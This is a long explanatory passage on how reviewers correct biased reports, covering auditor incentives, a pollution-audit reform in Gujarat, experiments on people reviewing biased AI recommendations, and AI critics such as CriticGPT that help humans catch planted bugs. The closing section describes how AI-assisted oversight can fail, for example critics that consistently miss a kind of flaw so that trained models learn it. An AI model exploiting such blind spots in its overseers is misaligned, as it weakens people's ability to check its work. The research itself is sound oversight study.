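As a benchmark, Patterson and colleagues consider an auditor who finds bias with a fixed probability, whatever the report says. A heavier penalty or more frequent detection then reduces the manager's bias. Neither changes β, the price response, because investors already subtract the average bias and their uncertainty about the manager stays the same.

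The table uses their formulas in a worked example to compare that benchmark with an auditor who reacts. In the example, q, τ, k and L all equal 1, ε averages 0.3, and investors have the same small uncertainty about ε as about earnings. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Average overstatement | Chance of detection | Undetected overstatement, on average | Price response (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
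| Fixed checking | 0.51 | 59% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Fixed checking, manager's penalty doubled | 0.40 | 59% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Auditor reacts | 0.59 | 59% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Auditor reacts, manager's penalty doubled | 0.46 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Auditor reacts, auditor's liability doubled | 0.42 | 84% | 0.07 | 0.79 |

If the auditor's checking stays fixed, doubling the manager's penalty reduces undetected overstatement. When the auditor can respond, doubling the penalty still makes managers about a fifth less biased, but the auditor checks less and undetected overstatement rises slightly.

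This happens because the share of the bias that auditors correct now depends on the size of the bias. On average, the chance of detection is L/k times the overstatement, so an auditor looks half as hard when the client overstates half as much. If b is the average overstatement, the undetected part is roughly b − (L/k)b², which is largest when the auditor detects bias half the time. When auditors catch more than half of the bias, a small reduction in overstatement increases the undetected part. When they catch less than half, the undetected part falls, but by less than it would with fixed checking.

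As in cheap talk, investors in the model lose information but aren't misled on average. When the penalty doubles, β falls from 0.69 to 0.61, so a report of good earnings moves the price less even though the average report is closer to the truth.

This happens because an auditor who checks high reports harder discourages exaggeration most at companies with poor results. A manager who gets caught ends up with a price equal to the true earnings, which is worse when those earnings are low. Reports therefore follow true earnings more closely. A heavier penalty makes this effect less important relative to the penalty itself, which bothers some managers more than others, so reports depend more on the manager's temperament and less on the company's results. In the example, the weight of temperament relative to earnings rises from 0.76 to 0.84.

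Raising the auditor's liability works much better, as the last row shows. The auditor checks more, the manager exaggerates less in response, and the price responds more to the report. Making audits cheaper has the same effects. So in this model, someone who wants more informative accounts should improve the auditor's incentives before punishing managers more. Patterson and colleagues suggest that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that strengthened audit committees, might have made accounts less useful if auditors expected less bias and so relied more on managers' reports.

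This result may depend on the model's assumptions. Fischer and Verrecchia reached the opposite conclusion about penalties, and their model differs in more than the absence of an auditor. It assumes that investors don't know how much the manager gains from a high price. In Patterson and colleagues' model, investors don't know how much the penalty hurts the manager, which is why a heavier penalty amplifies differences between managers. Patterson and colleagues chose this assumption partly because Fischer and Verrecchia's has no simple linear solution once an auditor reacts. They also assume that an auditor who finds bias always exposes it, while real auditors often find errors that stay in the accounts.

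Existing data don't settle the question. Patterson and colleagues point to a 1995 study by Warfield, Wild and Wild, which found that share prices respond more to reported earnings when managers own more of the company. Their model can explain this. Managers with more shares have more to gain from exaggerating, so auditors check harder and investors trust the result. But the study also found fewer signs of biased reporting at these companies, whereas a stronger incentive to exaggerate should, by itself, produce more. The model fits both findings only if these companies also tend to hire stronger auditors. That is plausible, but auditors weren't assigned at random, so it's hard to separate the effect of ownership from that of the auditor.

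### Reviewing a report that is already public

Auditors may also press less for corrections when a company has already announced its earnings, because an adjustment then means telling the market that the figure was wrong. About 70% of US public companies now announce their annual earnings before the audit is finished, on average 16 days before the date of the audit report. Until 2004, about 75% waited until that date or later. The change came mainly because new auditing standards made audits longer while companies kept to their usual announcement dates.

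In *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion*, Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder (2018) tested how early release affected the judgments of 114 experienced auditors, mostly partners and directors. Each auditor reviewed the same invented company, which had counted future tax savings at full value. This was reasonable only if the company earned enough profit to use them, and its profit forecasts were at the optimistic end of the range. In a memo, the auditor's own tax specialists questioned the forecasts. Half of the auditors read that the company had already announced its earnings, and the other half read that the announcement was still a draft. Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the audit committee. The ordinary committee met the legal requirements, while the strong one also asked probing questions and helped resolve accounting disputes.

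The auditors then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely they were to require an adjustment:

| | Earnings still in draft | Earnings already announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit committee | 7.69 | 6.46 |
| Strong audit committee | 8.12 | 7.79 |

With an ordinary committee, the announcement lowered the rating by 1.23 points, and auditors were about as likely to let the figure stand as to correct it. With a strong committee, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The statistical evidence for the main effect is not overwhelming (one-tailed p = 0.028), and the auditors did not risk losing a client or being sued. But the result fits earlier research cited by Bhaskar and colleagues, in which companies that announced before the audit report were more likely to restate their accounts later.

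The experiment also offers some evidence of how the auditors came to accept the figure. Those who said they were trying to build a justifiable case for it tended to open fewer of six optional documents. They skipped both documents that contradicted management and documents that supported it, though the correlations were weak (about −0.2), so they seem to have looked less overall rather than searched for favourable evidence. In the affected group, 70% of the auditors thought their peers would have reached the same judgement whether or not the company had announced its earnings. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was unintentional. If they are right, asking auditors whether they felt swayed would not reveal it.

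Here the audit committee supports the auditor in arguments with management, whereas in Caskey and colleagues' model it rewrites the report. But strong committees may be rare in practice. In an earlier survey that Bhaskar and colleagues cite, chief financial officers said the committee often hears about a disagreement only after managers and auditors have settled it.

An early announcement sometimes leaves little to correct. Auditors in the study estimated that, on average, 18% of audit hours remained when their clients announced early. Most said the significant accounting estimates were largely settled by then, but 27% answered in the upper half of the scale for how open those estimates remained.

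A 2003 experiment by Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher found the opposite effect. Auditors felt more pressure when the client had already published the disputed accounting in quarterly reports, yet they were less likely to accept it. The results may conflict because the two experiments used different accounting problems and auditors with different levels of experience. Bhaskar and colleagues think it more likely that auditors resisted because publishing before the audit was unusual at the time, which made the pressure too obvious for them to give in and still think of themselves as objective. Now that most companies publish first, auditors may no longer notice the pressure. In the newer experiment, auditors with more clients that announced early were less likely to require an adjustment.

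## Pollution audits in Gujarat: checking the checkers

Audit adjustments show how much bias auditors removed from a company's accounts, but usually nobody measures the profit again to see how much remained. Pollution is easier to measure twice, because another team can sample the same chimney a few days later. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used repeat measurements to find out how much auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat understated factories' pollution, and tested a reform meant to make the auditors more accurate.

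### Plants that hired their own auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results. The auditor was supposed to review the plant independently and the regulator to judge the results, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

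The regulator could revoke an auditor's licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still choose a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the price plants paid, auditors probably skipped many of the measurements.

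The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. This resembles the cheap-talk equilibrium in which the judge ignores the message. Because the regulator never followed up on the audits, industry went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

### Too many readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit for 73% of plants. A cluster of readings on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching, and it can be a sign of bias. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors chose these values because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one.

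To find the true values, they sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. These backchecks measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant with the same methods. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plants, so the plants in the study could not become their clients.

| Particles in chimney gas | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
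|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Bunching can also have innocent causes. Plants may spend just enough on cleaning to get under the limit, or the government may have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. But the backcheck readings didn't bunch, as they would have in either case.

From the auditors' readings alone, a regulator could see that something was odd, but not how large the bias was, if there was any. The share of plants over the limit could have been anywhere from 7%, if every reading was honest, to 80%, if every reading in the bunched range hid a violation. A smooth distribution would not have proved that the auditors were honest either, since an auditor could avoid creating a spike by spreading invented readings evenly below the limit.

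Across all eight pollutants, 84.5% of auditors' readings were within the limit, compared with 55.7% of backchecks. If the backchecks are right, at least a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant were false. On average, auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations of the backcheck readings. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

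A backcheck can reveal directional bias without being exact, because day-to-day swings in pollution roughly cancel over hundreds of pairs of readings. But the second team has to be free of the auditor's bias. A backcheck also can't reveal pollution that both teams miss, such as waste that a plant releases somewhere other than the usual outlet.

Adding 0.30 to every reading would correct only the average, like investors' discount for the average manager, and would be unfair to the better auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by the same economists, found that some auditors performed well even though quality was low overall.

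### The reform

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform in 2009 and 2010 around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They listed 633 small and medium-sized plants that seemed to need an audit and randomly assigned half of those in each region to the reform. After collecting more detailed information, they removed ineligible plants from both groups by the same criteria, which left 233 plants in the reform group and 240 under the old rules.

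The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. The engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
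4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For each pollutant, the accuracy score was

(auditor's reading − backcheck) / standard deviation of the backchecks

The researchers averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two results. Because the differences keep their signs, the measure suits a reform aimed at directional bias, but it also lets an auditor offset an understatement of water pollution by overstating air pollution.

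### More accurate reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' errors in the two groups. The first three rows of the table show how many more readings were within the limit in the audits than in the backchecks. The last three show the average understatement in standard deviations, with a minus sign for an overstatement.

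| | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Excess compliance, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess compliance, water | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Excess compliance, air | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |
| Understatement, all pollutants | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Understatement, water | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Understatement, air | 0.23 | −0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 81% and the average understatement of pollution by about 70%, though part of the 70% comes from opposite errors cancelling out. Auditors in the reform group still understated water pollution by 0.20, but they slightly overstated air pollution, which brings the combined figure down to 0.09. The separate estimates for water and air are imprecise, so the overstatement may be due to chance.

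Plants running more cleanly on audit days probably explains little of the 28.8-point gap. They could have done this because they knew the audit date in advance but not the backcheck date, and even an honest auditor would then have recorded low readings. But plants in the reform group also knew their audit dates, and their gap was only 5.4 points.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed reports. Pollution at reform plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.10). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower.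 The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a case study from the four economists' research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which does not show this difference between the two.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

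Over the two years, the readings that auditors sent to the regulator were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reform plants than at the others, and the reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher. Without an independent measurement, the regulator could easily have wrongly concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

Backchecks of auditors' readings also don't cover plants that never file a report. About 30% of plants in the study didn't file in a given year. The fall in pollution was smaller, and not statistically significant, among plants that did file. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants tended not to report.

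### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment and backchecks all started together, so the experiment measured only the effect of the whole package. It had too few plants to test each part separately.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at reform plants than at plants outside the reform. So the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. It also didn't work just by making firms richer, because a richer firm could have spent more on its audits in both groups.

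Accuracy pay began a year later, so there is separate evidence for its effect. Reported pollution at reform plants had been falling, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the new pay started. The new pay is a likely cause, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers explained the pay formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors also learned how accurate they had been. The mix of participating firms changed too. The comparison also uses reported pollution rather than the auditors' errors, because the colleges hadn't backchecked plants under the old rules in the first year.

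The evidence for backchecks is more tentative. Late in the study, audit firms with a recently backchecked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected checks. Their accuracy didn't change at reform plants, where they already expected checks.

No comparison in the experiment isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would win business despite the backchecks. If auditors received more money without checks, they could keep it or hand some back to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The higher fee probably helped mainly by covering costs, since the researchers estimate that proper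 measurement raised an auditor's costs by 26,000 rupees per audit and that the fee rose by only 21,000.

### Random checks and targeted inspections

The regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the economists' model, inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

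A regulator with few inspectors does best to send them where it expects the worst violations, but targeting backchecks the same way would cause problems. If backcheckers visited only suspicious plants, they would overestimate how much auditors understate pollution on average, and auditors of other plants would have less reason to be honest. More accurate audits would presumably also help the regulator choose which plants to inspect, since the 2018 study found that its information about pollution was poor despite its successful targeting.

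No independent team seems to have repeated the audit experiment, so the evidence comes from one heavily industrial state over two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if backcheckers started colluding with auditors.

Governments have adopted parts of the reform. Gujarat's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study, according to 3ie, which supported the research. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random across the state and that plants pay a fixed fee, but doesn't say whether the backchecks continued. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment for environmental audits nationwide. Its rules leave fees to later guidelines and put an agency in charge of monitoring auditors' performance. If that agency relies on the auditors' own reports, it will struggle to judge their bias, as Gujarat's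 regulator did before the backchecks.

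## People who review biased AI recommendations

Researchers who study AI advice can often write the advice themselves, so they know the reporter's bias before the experiment starts. They show a recommendation to a person, who can overrule it, and measure how much of the bias survives in the person's decision. Duflo and colleagues, by contrast, needed a second team of engineers to find out how far Gujarat's auditors had understated pollution.

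### Hiring with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates for interviews. Each screen described one occupation and showed five résumés, from which participants had four minutes to pick three. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four had equally good work histories, and their names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Each remaining selection therefore favoured one group by two candidates to one.

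Participants first chose without AI. They then saw three more screens in random order, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral on one, mildly biased on another and severely biased on the third. To set the mild level, Wilson and colleagues ran the résumés through three real language models, which favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Each level of bias also had a reversed version that favoured the non-White candidates by the same margin.

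Without AI, participants favoured White candidates on 49% of screens for well-paid jobs and 41% for low-paid ones. Neither figure differed significantly from the results with neutral AI (49% and 54%). The reviewers therefore seem to have had little bias of their own, so the correction share is roughly the fraction of the gap between the AI's rate and 50% that they closed. The last column below shows this share, calculated from the published rates.

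| AI's bias and type of job | AI favours White candidates | Participants favour White candidates | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, well paid | 73.7% | 75.0% | −6% |
| Mild, well paid, mirror image | 26.3% | 25.0% | −6% |
| Mild, badly paid | 76.5% | 70.4% | 23% |
| Mild, badly paid, mirror image | 23.5% | 22.7% | −3% |
| Severe, well paid | 100% | 90.4% | 19% |
| Severe, well paid, mirror image | 0% | 9.3% | 19% |
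| Severe, badly paid | 100% | 84.8% | 30% |
| Severe, badly paid, mirror image | 0% | 13.8% | 28% |

A negative share means that participants leaned slightly further than the AI did. Overall, they removed about 3% of the mild bias and 24% of the severe bias. But more bias remained in the severe case, where their choices averaged 38 points from an even split, compared with 24 points in the mild case.

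### Do people correct obvious bias more?

Wilson told reporters, according to HR Dive, that people were willing to accept the AI's bias unless it was obvious. The difference between 3% and 24% fits this, but is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the AI favours White candidates on 74% of screens, participants who favour them even more often can offset others who resist the AI. When it favours them on 100% of screens, nobody can favour them more often, so every departure counts as a correction, even a careless one.

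The mild figure is also imprecise. Wilson and colleagues discarded 429 neutral and mildly biased trials because of an error in the recommendations, so each mild rate is probably based on about 70 decisions. With so few decisions, the true share could be 20 points higher or lower, and the difference between the two levels is barely more than chance could produce.

Participants also had no real chance to notice the mild bias, because each saw only one mildly biased screen. A tendency to favour one group three times out of four only becomes apparent over many screens. A recruiter who reads hundreds of recommendations might notice it, but only by keeping count.

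Whether people notice a bias may depend on its direction as well as its size. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues looked at participants who said the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to them. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, with White candidates in well-paid jobs and others in badly paid ones, changed these participants' choices by only 4% on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. These participants may have resisted a familiar kind of discrimination but missed a less familiar one, while believing they had ignored the AI in both cases.

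*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy: implicit association tests, which many employers use in bias training. Their test measured how quickly participants paired racial groups with words for high or low status. Some participants took it before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, and about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-paid ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

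The test's effect did not clearly differ when the AI was biased. The test may have changed the reviewers' own slant (a in the earlier formula) without raising the correction share (c). Such a slant would help counter an AI that favours White candidates for well-paid jobs, but would add to the bias of an AI with the opposite preference.

### Overruling the AI without correcting it

A reviewer who often overrules the AI can still have a low correction share. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice about 55% of the time in both cases, so they rejected many recommendations but were no more likely to reject those from the discriminatory AI.

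The decisions participants substituted for the AI's were also biased. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reports that participants overruled the AI in line with their discriminatory preferences, for example by treating some nationalities as more reliable. Courts may have the same problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk-assessment tools, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race was one predictor of when judges departed from the tool's advice, and the departures resulted in longer sentences for Black offenders.

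Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which gave shortlists higher scores for fairer gender balance. The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699, the shortlists recruiters chose from them scored 0.791, and shortlists from manual searches without AI scored 0.813. Review therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the AI and recruiters working alone. When recruiters looked through the AI's list and then searched by hand, their searches produced the fairest results, perhaps because the recruiters were making up for what the list lacked. If so, this cancellation of the AI's bias depended on recruiters being able to search beyond its list.

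### Reviewers who start from their own view

People may resist advice more when they have already committed to an answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one much riskier than the other, and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect.

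If that difference were bias, the participants would have removed 63% of it, far more than in the hiring experiment. Most of them moved about halfway towards the recommendation, and 19% didn't revise at all, without finding anything wrong with the advice. A reviewer who does this discounts good advice by the same fraction as bad advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar compromise among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. Their final estimates were roughly

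0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

plus a constant. This is a case of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. If the AI says 40% for an image where the truth is 20%, its error raises the expert's final estimate by about 9 points. That can matter a great deal, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, and an expert who would have said 20% may now say 29%.

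In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert started on the right side of the 25% line and followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The experts' average distance from the truth still fell from about 14 points to 12, so the AI helped on the whole. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, they gave the AI's estimate more weight. They didn't cross to the wrong side more often, but when they did, they ended up 28 points from the truth instead of 19.

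The weight of 0.44 may exaggerate the AI's influence, because Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI. An expert who looked more carefully the second time would have moved towards an accurate AI estimate even without seeing it.

### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

A reviewer who accepts a false claim may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, or may be good at it but require too little evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It uses the hit rate H, which is how often someone says yes when yes is correct, and the false alarm rate F, which is how often they say yes when no is correct:

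sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the cases apart. The threshold is how much evidence a person needs before saying yes, so people who say yes more readily have a lower threshold.

Suppose that a reviewer checks 100 true claims and 100 false ones, first alone and then with an AI's recommendations.

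| | Alone | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 63 | 75 |
| False claims accepted | 25 | 37 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 138 | 138 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 0.17 | −0.17 |

The reviewer is right 69% of the time in both cases, so a company that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the recommendations had changed nothing. But the reviewer now accepts 112 claims instead of 88, including 1.5 times as many false ones as before, and wrongly rejects fewer true ones.

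Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found shifts of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme linked some of them. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. Compared with people working alone, it was 0.19 lower for those who saw the AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. The shift in the table is also 0.34.

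Another group could use the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Their threshold was only 0.09 lower than that of people working alone, which could be due to chance. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller conclude that this design protects people's standards of evidence. That may be right, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is small relative to the uncertainty in both figures. The participants may also have just followed the AI. People working alone were very reluctant to say yes, so if the AI's answer was yes more often than theirs, following it would have lowered the participants' threshold.

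Benk and Miller also report that experts were as susceptible as novices. The experts were members of the public who knew more about the task, and their knowledge improved their sensitivity but did not affect their threshold. This does not quite test whether recommendations move experts less, because that would require comparing the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, though their study had only 28 participants. Both results may be true, since years of professional practice probably give people more confidence in their own judgement than skill at word puzzles does.

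### Which errors reviewers miss

People, like AI reviewers, find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors that had wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that could not be recognised without applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Each rate comes from a handful of tables, so the exact values may not carry over to other material.

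Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As a result, they rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false objections, and their accuracy hardly changed (68% compared with 66%). The extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting the AI's figures. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

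People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, even after allowing for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong also had no effect, which suggests that people didn't change how much they discounted the AI's figures based on its recent record, at least over ten tables.

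### Telling reviewers that the AI is biased

If reviewers miss bias because they can't see it, showing it to them might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant parole to fictional offenders. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations plus a chart of how strongly the AI was biased and against which racial group. The order of the three parts varied.

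Daish and colleagues measured the difference between each participant's rates of denying parole to Black and to White offenders. The average difference was smallest with the chart, and the researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But they ignored the sign of each participant's difference, so random variation couldn't cancel out. That variation shrinks as each person makes more decisions. People who tossed a coin for every offender would show an average difference of C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where n is the number of decisions each person makes about each group and C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

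| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about each racial group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average difference in the experiment | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Average difference from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The coin tosses, which involve no bias, reproduce the result almost exactly. Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions. Still, on this measure the experiment gives little reason to think that the charts or the AI made anyone fairer.

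The experiment also couldn't show whether people correct a biased AI, because the AI's recommendations treated both groups equally. Random numbers determined what the charts showed. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%). A better test would bias the AI's recommendations, as Wilson and colleagues did, and describe that bias accurately to half of the reviewers.

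### What the next judge would receive

Nearly all of these experiments end once the reviewer has chosen. In practice, a recruiter's shortlist goes to a hiring manager and a pathologist's estimate goes to the doctor who plans the treatment, but the experiments don't measure how much these later judges trust the reviewer's decision. So they provide estimates of c, and sometimes a, but not of the judge's discount d.

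The hiring reviewers removed less than 1 of the roughly 25 points of mild bias, so a manager who trusted the list more because a person had checked it, and cut the discount by even 1 point, would have cut it by too much.

We can make a similar estimate for concealment from Beck and colleagues' results. Suppose an AI's report contains 100 errors of each kind: wrong digits, figures from the wrong place, and broken rules. A reviewer who catches 82%, 77% and 31% of them, respectively, finds 190 and leaves 110, of which 69 are broken rules. A judge with the same abilities who checks independently then catches 49% of the remaining errors, compared with the reviewer's 63% of the original errors. The real drop could be larger, because the errors that one person misses within each kind are probably harder than average for the next person to catch too.

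A judge might instead ask two people to review the same AI output and rely on it where they agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when both reviewers have seen the same suggestions. They cite research by Fort and Sagot in which people who corrected a machine's text labels made errors that were more systematic than those of people who labelled from scratch.

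## AI critics that help a human evaluator

Someone who gets only an AI's recommendation has to find its faults unaided. Researchers have tried adding a second AI, a critic, to point them out. The model that writes the answer is then the reporter, the critic is the reviewer, and the person who rates the answer is the judge. The critic can't change the answer, so it removes a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the person then accepts the objection. Leaving aside flaws the person would find anyway,

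correction share = share of flaws the critic raises × share of those objections the person accepts

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI first tested AI critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human criticisms of summaries. They then asked people to list a summary's flaws, and showed some of them eight criticisms from a model. The people who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

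To check that the critic helped people find real flaws, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it, so more than half still went unnoticed with the critic's help. With the critic, people also raised more invalid objections, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2, because they raised more objections of every kind. The models seemed able to identify some bad summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them, which doesn't help a person who sees only the written criticisms.

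McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved on to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that learned from human ratings of its critiques. Such ratings are unreliable if the rater doesn't know what is wrong with the code, so the researchers had contractors plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
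2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing what they should have caught.
4. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and training pushes the critic towards critiques that this model scores highly.

### The critic, the human and the team

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT made.

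Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that covered far more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT covered by itself. The contractors mainly helped by removing bad objections. Together, they and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided humans. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so a flaw that CriticGPT missed probably stayed in the code.

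McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic raised a problem, people who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. People who gave a second rating without a critique did so in 6% of cases. Some of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic raised a problem, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. Reading an objection may also make people harsher.

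McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. If a critic always misses the same kind of flaw, ratings will lean the same way across thousands of answers, and a model trained on those ratings may learn to produce that flaw. This is an untested inference, because a test would have required training models with and without the critic, which was too expensive.

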